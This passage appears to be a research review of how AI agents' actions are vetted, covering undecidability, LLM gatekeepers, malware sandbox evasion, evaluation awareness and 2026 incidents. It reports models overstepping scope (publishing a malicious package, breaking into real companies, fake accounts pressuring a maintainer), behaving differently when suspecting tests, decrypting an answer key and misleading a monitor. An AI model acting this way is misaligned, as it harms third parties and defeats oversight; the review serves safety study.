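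Real computers also have finite memory, so a program running on one must eventually finish or repeat a state. In theory, somebody could therefore solve the halting problem for any actual machine by waiting to see which happens. In practice, the wait could be too long for anyone, even with a very small computer. Evans considers one with 16 kilobytes of memory, or 131,072 bits. Its memory can be in 2^131,072 different states, a number with more than 39,000 digits.

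### 2.2 million random programs

All of these proofs rely on programs constructed to cause trouble. To find out how often trouble arises in random programs, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million of them for a simple simulated machine, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6% were unsafe. The test ran each program for a fixed number of steps and passed it if the forbidden operation had not occurred.

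At 8 steps, the test missed none of the unsafe 4-instruction programs but 30.2% of the unsafe 24-instruction ones. Longer runs reduced the miss rate for the 24-instruction programs to 2.9% at 16 steps and 0.2% at 32. The test missed two programs at 64 steps and none at 128 or more.

In a similar test for leaks, between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs failed, depending on program length, and watching them for longer, up to 4,096 steps, made no difference. Pérez-Acle examined the failures at 1,024 and 4,096 steps and found that all of them were programs that published the same endless sequence in both runs but at different speeds, so one output was always ahead of the other when the test stopped.

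Pérez-Acle also tested eight gatekeepers, each against a program built to contradict it. One gatekeeper ran the program for the entire time allowed and was always right. The other seven took shortcuts, such as running the program for half the time or searching its code for the forbidden operation, and all were wrong at every time limit from 8 to 1,024 steps.

The figure of 128 steps isn't a guide to how long a real sandbox should run. Random programs have little in common with the scripts that agents write, and Pérez-Acle says that the simulations do not estimate how deployed agents behave. A useful script may run for billions of steps and delete something only at the end. Still, the contrast between the random programs and the constructed ones suggests that undecidability rarely causes errors by accident, and that longer observation quickly improves the results when nobody has designed a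 program to beat the test. If somebody has, a longer test may not help, because the program can wait until the test ends. How often real malware does this is an empirical question.

### How far this applies to agents

The impossibility proofs apply only when the thing under inspection is an arbitrary program, the rule concerns its behaviour, and the checker must give a correct verdict every time. Much of the vetting of agents does not meet all three conditions.

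#### Many actions are not general programs

Software can check a call that deletes one named file by comparing its operation and target against a list of permissions. The halting problem does not arise, because the call contains no loop.

McCann (2026), who works for the company Mashin, argues in *The Two Boundaries* that developers should build whole systems in this way. The agent's programs would only compute and produce structured requests, and a separate component would carry out or refuse each request. Whether a request has the required permission is decidable, even if an arbitrary program produced it. McCann also argues that judging programs by their behaviour must always leave gaps. But Schneider and his colleagues showed that a monitor that sees each step before it happens can enforce many rules exactly, and the component McCann proposes is itself a kind of monitor. He therefore goes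 too far when he claims that no monitor can determine in general whether the next action of an arbitrary program will break a rule.

Structured requests also leave some hard questions open. A permitted email may still have the wrong attachment, and a simple request to run a script may start any program.

#### Restricted languages

Questions about a program may be decidable if its language can't express every computation. Pérez-Acle classified all 2,744 versions of a three-state machine without error. Practical systems often use a looser restriction, in which the checker accepts only programs it can analyze. Linux, for example, lets users load small programs into its kernel through a system called eBPF. A verifier admits the programs it can prove safe and rejects all others, including some that are safe. With *proof-carrying code*, the programmer supplies a proof of safety, and the checker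 only has to verify it.

The cruder such a checker is, the more useful work it rejects. One that rejects any program containing the forbidden operation never admits an unsafe program. In Pérez-Acle's tests on small machines, it also rejected 28% of the safe three-state machines and 53% of the safe five-state ones, because they contained the operation but never reached it. On 483,641 short programs, a more careful combination of proof methods settled 98.2% of the cases for the "never" rule and made no mistakes. For confidentiality, it settled only 42.6% of the programs whose correct classification Pérez-Acle could establish.

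Rules can also be too complex to analyse. Ray (2026) proves in *What Can Be Enforced?* that it is undecidable whether a rule set can ever block anything if the rules may use two counters that can be increased, decreased and tested for zero. If the counters only go up and each rule compares one of them with a fixed limit, then, under a few further restrictions, software can always find the answer. These simpler rules can still express a daily cap on payments to each recipient, or a ban on sending anything after the user has withdrawn access.

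#### A checker may abstain

A checker that can answer "don't know" needn't ever be wrong. Pérez-Acle works out when this is good enough. Let *P* be the set of programs the rules permit, *O* the programs the gatekeeper is obliged to admit, and *A* the ones it actually admits. The gatekeeper does its job if

*O* ⊆ *A* ⊆ *P*

The gatekeeper must admit every program the agent needs and no forbidden ones. It may admit or reject permitted programs that nobody needs. A gatekeeper that always reaches a verdict can do this exactly when some decidable set *A* contains *O* and is contained in *P*. Such a set is easy to find if a company's agent needs only a few simple kinds of command, but none exists if the agent must be able to run every safe program.

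A coding agent falls somewhere in between, because it has to run code that nobody has seen before. When inspection of such code is inconclusive, the practical response is to pass the action to a person, a sandbox or a monitor.

Undecidability also explains few of the errors measured in real checks. The proofs assume a precisely stated rule. Most errors by Anthropic's classifier concerned what the user had agreed to, which nobody had stated precisely in cases like that of the old branches.

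### Fallible judges and irreversible effects

Ray's July 2026 paper deals directly with agents. It considers gates that must allow or block each tool call before the call takes effect. A gate that always has the correct facts can enforce only safety properties, and only those its memory can track. Ray's example of a rule it cannot enforce is "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". If the gate allows a payment, the confirmation may never come, and nobody can take the payment back. If it blocks the payment, it may stop a customer who was about to confirm. A mechanism that held the payment until the confirmation arrived would solve the problem. Tether's proxy does something similar when it holds network requests until there is a verdict, but holding works only for actions that can wait.

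Often the gate doesn't have the correct facts. For example, deciding whether an email contains private information takes judgement, and a model will sometimes get it wrong. For any fixed set of information, there is a lowest possible false positive rate for each false negative rate. Combining judges or adding software around them can't lower that limit if they all use the same information, but giving them more information can. Ray presented each of 123 tool calls twice, once as requested by the user and once as requested by an untrusted tool output. Without the source of the request, the two versions were identical, so a judge could only guess. When the source was included, a model with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorised version the higher risk score in 96.7% of pairs, and one with 3 billion did so in 56.1%, counting ties as half.

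Ray also tried to turn fallible judges into gates with a guaranteed error rate. The usual method is to test a judge on known examples and then make it strict enough that the chance of missing a dangerous action stays below a chosen limit. The limit has to be low if the agent takes many steps. To keep the risk for a 20-step session below 5%, dividing 5% by 20 gives a limit of 0.25% per step. In a test of 23 judges on 97 ordinary instructions and 35 malicious ones, even a limit of 5% for a single decision made every judge block everything. With a limit of 10%, the mid-sized model Gemma-2-9B missed 1% of the malicious instructions and blocked 78% of the ordinary ones.

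These results may make the judges look worse than they are. Ray used half of the instructions to set each threshold and the other half to test it, which left only 17 or 18 malicious examples for setting it. Under the standard formula, a 5% guarantee needs at least 19, even if the judge catches every one. A larger test might have produced a usable gate, but the guarantee would have covered only actions resembling the examples. When Ray added a short phrase to the text that the judges read, without changing the instruction itself, the miss rates of 8 of the 11 judges rose by 20 to 60 percentage points.

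Blocking an action can also change what the agent does next. Ray ran an agent through 949 tasks containing attacks, with and without a gate. A strict gate reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it intervened in 78% of calls, and the share of tasks the agent completed fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. With a lenient gate, which intervened in 12% of calls, 30 attacks succeeded, and the drop from 45 could be due to chance.

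In another comparison on 389 tasks, the strict gate prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, but 5 others succeeded only when it was present. The lenient gate prevented 29, and 22 others succeeded only when it was present. Some of these additional successes may reflect ordinary variation between runs. But an agent whose action is blocked tries something else, which may be safer or more dangerous than the blocked action. Most published error rates are measured on a fixed list of actions, so they don't account for what the agent does after a refusal.

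## Does behaviour in a sandbox predict behaviour outside it?

A trial run is useful only if the action would behave much the same when run for real. The longest record of evidence on this question comes from malware analysis. Analysts have run suspicious programs in sandboxes since at least 2007, and antivirus companies record what such programs do on customers' computers, so researchers can compare the two.

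### Why analysts started running programs

Moser, Kruegel and Kirda (2007), in *Limits of Static Analysis for Malware Detection*, tested how easily a disguise could defeat scanners that look for known malicious code. They rewrote three computer worms, which four commercial scanners all recognised, so that the code looked different but did the same things. Two of the scanners then missed all three worms, and the other two missed one each. A more advanced research detector, which searched the code for a pattern of malicious behaviour, recognised all three originals but none of the disguised copies.

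Moser and colleagues concluded that running programs was a "necessary complement" to reading them. Their sample of three worms was small, and the miss rates are out of date because none of the scanners worked like a language model reading a script. But their argument doesn't depend much on those rates, because a disguised program still has to act when it runs. Blocking every disguised program wouldn't solve the problem, because legitimate companies also disguise their code to protect it from competitors.

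### How long to watch

Küchler, Mantovani and colleagues (2021) found in *Does Every Second Count?* that researchers had set time limits for sandbox runs ranging from 30 seconds to an hour, and had rarely given a reason. To find out what limits companies used, Küchler's team submitted a harmless test program that reported back every ten seconds while it ran. It ran in 32 sandboxes, typically for between 30 seconds and 4 minutes.

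They then ran 100,000 Windows programs, about 86,000 of them malicious, for up to 15 minutes each. To measure new behaviour, they counted basic blocks, which are short stretches of code with no branches inside them. A block that runs for the first time is a sign that the program is doing something new. Counting system calls would have exaggerated the amount of new behaviour, because a program that encrypts a thousand files repeats the same few calls.

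Most programs either finished within two minutes or ran for more than ten. Of all the blocks that ran during the 15 minutes, 98% ran in the first two, and the last five minutes added 0.2%. A classifier that used the first two minutes of system calls distinguished malicious programs from harmless ones about as well as one that used the first ten.

The 98% is a share of the code that ran, not of the code in the program. Küchler and colleagues measured both:

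relative coverage = blocks run by minute 2 / blocks run by minute 15 ≈ 98%

absolute coverage = blocks run by minute 15 / all blocks in the program ≈ 22%

In a program with 1,000 blocks and average coverage, about 216 blocks would run, 212 of them in the first two minutes, and the other 784 would never run. Most programs ran between 10% and 40% of their blocks. The harmless programs averaged only 24%, so low coverage is not a sign that a program is hiding something. Unused code may handle errors, provide features that nobody requested, or depend on conditions that the sandbox didn't meet. Watching for longer usually doesn't change those conditions.

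Blackmoon, a family of malware that steals banking details, tries to insert its code into particular programs on the victim's computer. None of those programs was running in the sandbox, so the malware stopped soon after it started, and running it for an hour would have revealed no more than running it for a minute.

Malware can also wait until a test is over, as the programs in the undecidability proofs could. In this study, only about 3% of the malicious programs used the most common method of pausing to wait more than three minutes.

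However, Küchler and colleagues excluded about one in ten programs because they did too little when run, so the 98% applies only to the rest. Some of the excluded programs were broken, but others had probably detected the sandbox. The right run length also depends on what the analyst is looking for. Küchler and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment with runs of up to an hour, in which the first five minutes revealed only 23.6% of the network destinations that programs contacted. The same block of code can contact a new address each time it runs, so a short run that covers nearly all the active code may still miss destinations.

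### From the sandbox to real machines

*ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (Kaya, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests whether malware detectors that work in a sandbox also work on ordinary computers. It uses three published machine-learning methods. Each estimates whether a program is malicious from a trace, which is a list of the program's actions, such as creating a file or starting another program.

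An antivirus company recorded the real-machine traces on customers' Windows computers in more than 100 countries in the first half of 2018. The traces, about a million in total, came from 900 malicious and 25,000 harmless programs. The company's earlier checks had failed to classify any of these programs, and the malicious ones had infected real computers. The sandbox traces came from two commercial services and covered programs from about the same time. Kaya and colleagues trained the detectors on programs first seen before April 2018 and tested them on later ones, so that no detector could learn from malware newer than the programs it was tested on.

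| Traces used for training | Traces used for testing | Malware caught |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Sandbox | About 95% |
| Sandbox | Real machines | About 17% |
| Real machines | Real machines | About 49% |

In every row, the detector was set to flag 1% of harmless programs. On the real-machine test set, which had about 400 malicious programs and 8,100 harmless ones, a detector trained in a sandbox would catch about 68 of the malicious programs, and one trained on real machines would catch about 196. Each would raise about 81 false alarms.

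#### Harder programs

Part of the drop is unrelated to the sandbox and arises because antivirus software runs its quick checks first. A behavioural detector on a real machine therefore receives only the programs that those checks could not classify. Even the harmless ones can be difficult to judge. Microsoft had published 7.8% of these harmless programs, and nearly all of its programs were updates to its own antivirus software, which change sensitive parts of the system much as malware does.

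To measure how much the mix of malware families affects detection, Kaya and colleagues gave the sandbox test set the same mix as the real machines. One detector's score on sandbox traces fell from 93% to 63%, and it caught only 17% on real machines. The harder mix therefore accounts for about 30 points of the fall, and most of the other 46 probably came from the change of environment. The split is approximate because two programs in the same family are not always equally hard to detect.

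#### Sandboxes that are too uniform

Programs behave much more consistently in a sandbox than on people's computers. Kaya and colleagues measured how much traces differed on a scale where 0 means identical and values near 1 mean almost nothing in common. Traces from programs by the maker of the Opera web browser differed by an average of 0.05 in one sandbox and 0.69 between real machines. For WannaCry, a program that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment, the figures were 0.16 and 0.44.

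As a result, the detectors learned peculiarities of the sandbox. In one of the two, 9% of the programs used for training left a trace linked to a particular application, and all of those programs were malware. On real machines, only 0.2% of programs left it, and none were malicious. Kaya and colleagues found more than 100 such misleading signs.

The detectors also learned that a very short trace suggests malware, probably because malware that detects a sandbox often stops early. On real machines, short traces were no more likely than other traces to come from malware.

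A sandbox can miss the ordinary behaviour of a harmless program. On people's computers, the launcher for the game platform Roblox either downloads a long list of game files or starts a game, apparently depending on what the user clicks. When the launcher was run in two sandboxes, it downloaded the files in one. In the other, it wrote a log file and stopped, probably because it had no internet connection. It didn't start a game in either sandbox, because there was no user to play one.

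#### What the 17% measures

The 17% comes from detectors that watched programs on real machines and judged them by patterns learned in a sandbox. It isn't the share of malware that a trial run catches, because the checker in a trial run judges what happened in the sandbox itself and doesn't need those patterns to hold elsewhere.

The 63% figure is a better guide to trial runs, because it is the share of malware caught from sandbox traces when the mix of malware families matched the mix that had got past earlier checks. The false negative rate would then be about 37%, compared with about 5% in the usual laboratory test. This large difference matters for anyone who plans to inspect actions first and send only the doubtful ones to a sandbox.

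The study's data are from 2018, come from one company's customers and leave out network activity. The real-machine training set had only about 500 malicious programs, so a company with more data might do better than 49%. In one experiment, training on a quarter, half and all of the data gave 35%, 41% and 46%. Kaya and colleagues doubt that more data alone would close the gap. On the other hand, they chose the detectors' settings using the test data, which usually inflates results.

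### How much depends on the machine

The real-machine traces came from a larger collection. *When Malware Changed Its Mind* (Avllazagaj, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) had used it to measure how much a program's behaviour varies, across 7.6 million runs on 5.4 million computers. Between computers, the number of actions a program took varied six times as much for malware as for harmless programs, and the number of files it created varied 15 times as much. Runs on the same computer weeks apart differed much less, so for malware the choice of machine matters more than the date of the test.

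Some of this variation has causes other than an attempt to avoid analysis. The Ramnit worm, for example, takes one series of actions only on computers with a particular weakness. An analyst whose sandbox lacks that weakness will never see those actions, while one whose sandbox has it may wrongly treat them as typical of the worm.

### Malware that looks for a sandbox

Some malware tries to avoid analysis. Maffia, Nisi and colleagues (2021) ran 183,340 Windows programs with a tool that recognises the publicly known techniques for detecting or frustrating analysis (*Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques*). The table gives the share of programs that used at least one of them.

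| Programs | Share using at least one known technique |
|---|---|
| Malware from 2016 | 32.0% |
| Malware from 2017 | 32.0% |
| Malware from 2018 | 29.8% |
| Malware from 2019 | 35.8% |
| Malware from 2020 | 40.4% |
| Malware from targeted campaigns | 29.6% |
| Harmless programs | 8.4% |

The 40% figure for 2020 covers techniques aimed at human analysts and their tools as well as at automated sandboxes, so it does not mean that 40% of malware would have escaped a sandbox. It also includes some techniques with legitimate uses, although Maffia and colleagues left out the four that were most often used innocently. The count may also miss some evasive malware, because their tool could not recognise unpublished techniques.

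The techniques seem to affect what an analyst would see. Maffia and colleagues' tool blocked those that would have revealed it, so most programs carried on as if they were not being analysed. About three-quarters of the malware that used such techniques showed little or no visible activity before the first one and much more after the last. In an ordinary sandbox, a program that detected the sandbox might have stopped before that activity began.

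Earlier estimates varied widely, partly because researchers were counting different things. A 2009 study cited by Maffia and colleagues found techniques aimed at one sandbox in only 0.03% of about 900,000 programs, while a 2012 study of 883 programs found that 81% had some way of detecting virtual machines. The rise from 32% to 40% is more reliable than a comparison between those studies because it comes from one method applied to five years of malware.

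Malware that avoids virtual machines has become less common. Maffia and colleagues suggest that this is because companies now run so many servers on virtual machines that malware avoiding them would miss valuable targets.

Sandboxes also have to keep up with changes in ordinary computers. Sui, Noureddine and colleagues (2026), in *A Measurement Study of AI-Environment Realism Gaps in Malware-Analysis Sandboxes*, looked for 450 traces that AI software can leave on a computer, and found 12 that were present on their three machines with AI tools but in none of seven sandboxes. Three machines are a small sample, and the result doesn't measure how often malware exploits the difference.

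### What defenders have tried

#### Comparing several environments

One response is to run the program in more than one environment and compare the results. If it acts in one and does nothing in another, its behaviour must depend on something that differs between them. Maffia and colleagues cite a 2008 experiment in which 40% of 6,900 malicious programs showed less malicious behaviour with analysts' tools attached than without them.

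How much it helps to run a program in several environments depends on how different the environments are. Avllazagaj and colleagues found that, on real computers, the file names seen on three machines covered an average of 90% of a program's runs, and that going beyond four machines added little. File names are features an analyst could use to recognise a program, so the result doesn't show that three machines reveal 90% of the harm.

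Adding a second sandbox does little to make up for a lack of training data from real machines. When Kaya and colleagues trained a detector on traces from both of their sandboxes, it caught at most 17.5% of the malware on real machines, hardly more than a detector trained on traces from one. They also trained detectors to give similar answers for different traces of the same program, and made the training examples more like the programs found on real machines. Together, these changes raised the share of malware caught from 17% to 22% for detectors trained on sandbox traces. A similar set of changes raised it from 49% to 52% for detectors trained on traces from real machines.

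The researchers also let a detector answer "don't know" when a trace looked unfamiliar. At the most cautious setting they tried, it caught 25.6% of the malware it judged. But it declined to judge 68% of the malware and 46% of the harmless programs, so someone would have had to check nearly half of the harmless programs another way.

#### Physical machines

Analysts can also use ordinary physical computers, which lack the telltale signs of a virtual machine. Maffia and colleagues say this means fewer runs and more complicated recording. Kaya and colleagues note that malware can sometimes detect these set-ups too, and neither study quantifies the improvement. Physical hardware also doesn't supply missing context, such as a user's documents and accounts.

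#### Exploring several paths

A third method tries to reach the code that a single run misses. Some earlier systems forced a program down branches it had not taken, but this can produce behaviour that would never occur on a real computer. *PFUZZER* (Bottura, D'Elia and Querzoni, 2025) describes a system that instead runs the program many times, each time changing what the program can detect about the machine. If a change leads to something new, such as a new file or a new stretch of code, the system keeps that change and builds on it in later runs. Analysts can recreate the same conditions to observe the behaviour.

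Bottura and colleagues tested a system on 1,078 malicious programs. In 36% of them, it revealed significant activity that the best competing system missed. In most of these cases, the program had also done something conspicuous in an ordinary run. An analyst could therefore watch a program do something harmful, correctly label it as malware, and still be unaware of much of what it can do.

The 36% is probably higher than it would be for malware in general, because Bottura and colleagues chose programs whose behaviour depends on their environment. The gain also requires many runs of each program. Running a program that many times may be reasonable for a package that thousands of people will install, but not for every command an agent proposes.

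### How far this applies to agents

The malware results apply most directly to agent skills, and they suggest that running a skill under different conditions is often more useful than running it for longer. If skills behave like Windows programs, Liu and colleagues' sixty-second limit may explain fewer of their "dormant" skills than the sandbox's missing files, accounts and inputs. This is uncertain because an agent spends part of each minute waiting for its model to respond, so a skill may get less done in that time than a Windows program would. The agent is also part of the environment, since the skills in AgentTrap revealed far more attacks with some agents than with others.

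Missing context also hides the effects of code that nobody intended to be harmful. The ninety-day cleanup script's effects appear only if the sandbox contains old files, just as Blackmoon's appeared only when its target programs were present.

Agent developers have an advantage over malware analysts. The person deploying an agent usually knows which machine the action will run on and can copy it, whereas a malware sandbox has to represent millions of computers that the analyst has never seen. Many agents also do their real work in a container or virtual machine, so the trial can take place in an almost identical one. In Caper, the trial is the real run, so there is usually no second run to predict.

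Figures for sandbox-aware malware are a poor estimate of how often agents' own commands behave differently in a sandbox. A malware author can spend weeks testing a program against well-known sandboxes before releasing it, whereas an agent typically composes a command in seconds and uses it once. An agent that is only overeager or mistaken also has no reason to make the command behave differently under observation. The malware figures are more relevant when a command starts a package or tool whose author did have time to prepare, or when the model itself recognises that it is being tested.

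Most malware research is also about whether a program is malicious, a question with the same answer on every computer. It helps little when the answer depends on what the user asked for, as with the old branches.

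## What changes when the agent can tell it is being checked

An agent chooses each action after reading everything in its conversation so far, which may include signs that it is in a test. A script may act differently in a sandbox than on another machine, as sandbox-aware malware does, but only if somebody wrote that difference into its code beforehand.

Vetting an action and vetting an agent are different tasks. If an agent writes a database cleanup script and a gatekeeper tests it on a copy of the database, the script is already finished, so the agent can't change it even if it could detect the test. The test can still mislead if the copy lacks something that the real database contains. If a company instead runs the agent itself in a sandbox for a week, sees nothing dangerous and gives it access to the live database, the agent may make different choices there. Agent skills raise both problems,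 because their scripts are fixed but an agent decides how to follow their instructions.

Under static inspection, an agent that expects somebody to read its proposed action can describe the action favourably, and the inspector may then approve something it would otherwise have refused. Containment is the least affected by an agent knowing it is being checked, because the sandbox limits the agent's actions whatever the agent believes, unless it finds a way out.

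If a check covers every real action, an agent that behaves well because it expects the check has still behaved well on real work. The trouble starts when somebody uses a test to decide how much freedom the agent should have later. Let *r* be the share of test runs that the model recognises as tests, *a* the rate of dangerous behaviour in those runs and *b* the rate in the others. Then

rate seen in the test = *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *b*

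If a model recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, but does something dangerous in 20% of the rest, testing will find dangerous behaviour in 2% of cases. On real work that the model never mistakes for a test, the rate would be closer to 20%.

### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, became a practical problem for testers in 2025. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reported that Apollo Research could not rule out evaluation awareness as a partial cause of Claude Sonnet 4.5's low deception rates. Longterm Wiki, an online knowledge base, puts that model's rate of detecting tests at 58%, against 22% for the earlier Opus 4.1. It adds that Apollo could not meaningfully assess the later Opus 4.6 because the model was so aware of being tested.

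Anthropic found in 2026 that, in about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, Claude Mythos Preview privately considered whether it was being tested. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that the rate rose sharply in scenarios about resisting shutdown and working with high autonomy, where testers most need trustworthy results.

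Testers often count how many times a model mentions a test in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. This count misses cases where the model recognizes a test but doesn't mention it. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model's awareness of being tested was significant and that the model did not always put it into words.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research organisation, measured in two ways whether models recognised that they were being tested, and got very different results. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), researchers gave eight models 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a named target that the model was allowed to attack. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test, meaning a test of its conduct and not its skill, in only 2% of runs.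 When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test 45% of the time. The question may have prompted the idea, and neither figure reliably measures what the model had recognised while working.

Järviniemi and colleagues also separate evaluation awareness from simulation awareness, which is the recognition that the surroundings are fake. A model that suspects it is being judged may behave better than usual, so the test underestimates the danger, while a model that thinks the website it is attacking is fake may behave worse, so the test overestimates it. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, stated that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for each of the other models.

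More realistic tests can reduce the problem. In separate work, UK AISI simulated a coding assistant working inside an AI company, and models suspected they were being tested much less often than in the standard version of the same testing software. The researchers also gave the models tasks summarised from the institute's own staff's real use of Claude Code, which let them separate suspicion caused by an odd task from suspicion caused by an odd environment.

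### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. In the 100 hacking challenges, Järviniemi and colleagues recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, such as a volunteer who maintains free software. They also recorded the main reason models gave when they held back.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
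|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's newer models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but they also suspected an alignment test far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell whether this suspicion explains the drop in attacks. In a related experiment, they read Opus 5.5's reasoning and found that suspecting a test generally led it not to attack. This is direct evidence that suspicion affects behaviour, although it relies on the model's own account of its reasons.

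Anthropic and AISI disagree about the cause, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Some evidence suggests that training matters. Anthropic took a half-trained version of Mythos 5 and continued its training with more exercises that reward a model for respecting limits, such as accepting that a task is impossible. The resulting model averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. But the scores came from simulated scenarios, so better recognition of tests could also have contributed to the lower score.

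GPT-6 Astra's results show that a single test may settle little. OpenAI tested whether models given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond their authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. The order was reversed in AISI's challenges, where GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was 7% and GPT-6 Astra's was 32%. The scenarios differed, and GPT-6 Astra's belief that its tool results were fake may have raised its rate in AISI's challenges. OpenAI acknowledges in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and that readers should weigh it alongside the findings on evaluation awareness.

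Recognizing a test can also help a model cheat. Anthropic reports that a Claude model once identified the benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answer key.

### The July 2026 incidents

A model can also make the opposite mistake and take real systems for a simulation. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which this appeared to have happened. In each, a model was doing a "capture the flag" exercise, in which it had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but the test environment, run by an outside partner, did have internet access.

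Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what each model did:

- Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its fictional target, found a real company with the same name and took data from it. It recognised that the company was real but carried on.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in PyPI, a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it. The model then used a password leaked by one of them to enter a security company's systems. Early on, it had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026.
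- An internal research model broke into an unrelated company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure, but its view had changed by the end of August. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it wrote that the models may have interpreted signs of the real internet in a way that let them keep believing they were in a simulation. It also blamed their willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task, and acknowledged that the false statement about internet access may have contributed. The investigation was unfinished, and Anthropic had not yet established how far the models knew that they had reached real systems or whether they had knowingly ignored the signs.

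#### What Anthropic found in September

For a fuller assessment published in September, Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the conversation. The copies correctly judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion only rarely, after about 1% of its actions.

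The researchers then replayed parts of the incidents with altered text to test whether believing the environment was simulated had caused the harm. For the internal research model, it probably had. They restarted the model at the point where it had stopped and let it take up to ten more actions. When its reasoning began with a statement that the environment was real, it stopped every time. It stopped 14% of the time with a neutral opening, and never when the opening said the environment was simulated. An agent that wrongly believes it is in a sandbox can therefore behave worse in a real environment, because it loses a reason to hold back.

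Mythos 5's behaviour is harder to explain by what it believed. When replays gave it stronger evidence that the system was real, just before it committed to publishing the package, the share in which it mentioned that possibility rose from about 11% to 88%. It still took actions outside the sandbox in about 45% of replays, much the same as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the package by the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of replays. Its talk of a simulation may have been partly a justification for something it was going to do anyway. Anthropic now says that its July claims about what the models believed, which it based on what they had written, were too strong.

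The habit may come partly from training, where models mostly work in simulations. Anthropic found tasks in which Mythos 5 had justified reckless or dishonest acts by reasoning that a website was fake. In one, it paid with a colleague's card because it believed, correctly, that the site was part of a sandbox. Such episodes made up only about 0.025% of its training, and Anthropic found no single root cause for the bias.

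#### A separate incident at AISI

AISI had a similar incident in July, but it had deliberately given the models internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code.

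Järviniemi and colleagues replayed that run with simulated tool results. They inserted up to 16 pieces of information into the model's summary of its earlier work, indicating that the maintainer was a real person who was not part of the exercise. With about four insertions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in every replay. Five of the six other models tested this way also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that doing so would harm real people.

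Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model writes that its surroundings are fake. By that standard, the attacks in the replays matter even though the replays were simulations. The July incidents support this recommendation, since Mythos 5 also wrote that its surroundings were fake while it was attacking real systems.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, is reviewing both sets of incidents. Its agreement with Anthropic gave it access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend.

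### Instructions instead of descriptions

In August, Anthropic advised testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If a claim turns out to be false, the model may resolve the contradiction by treating the internet it has found as fake. An instruction applies whether or not the internet is real.

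The September experiments partly support this. In replays of the Opus 4.7 incident, the model acted against the real company about 69% of the time. A record showing that the company had existed for years made almost no difference (67%), because the model had already identified the company as real and treated it as within the scope of the exercise. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read and changed nothing. A firmer note in the user's turn cut the rate to zero.

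Instructions can become less effective as an agent keeps working. A reminder to touch only the systems named in the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it was the last thing the model read, but in only 40% after three more turns. Instructions also sometimes failed in AISI's replays, where Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 when the researchers added an explicit order not to attack to the 16 other additions.

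Giving the agent a way to stop also helps. Anthropic told the internal research model that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. In every replay, the model ended the task within four turns of finding that its assigned target had gone down.

### When the agent writes for an inspector

An inspector that reads an agent's explanations may accept them. Anthropic tested this with a monitor that reviews transcripts after the agent has acted. When the monitor could read Mythos 5's reasoning, it flagged about 1% of the model's actions in the PyPI incident, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the targets were simulated. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the user's messages, tool calls and tool results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

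The model may not have intended to mislead anyone. Anthropic found no attempts to evade oversight, and reasoning that justifies an action to the model can also justify it to a monitor. There is slight evidence, though, that Mythos 5 adjusted its answers to its audience. When asked during replays whether it might be doing real harm, it acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time, and 27% when it was assured that its answer was a private note the operators would not read.

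These results support the decision to hide the agent's prose from auto mode's classifier. Anthropic calculated that the classifier would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's. It would have blocked only 7% of the internal research model's actions, perhaps because they looked like an ordinary hacking exercise, which the classifier's instructions permitted.

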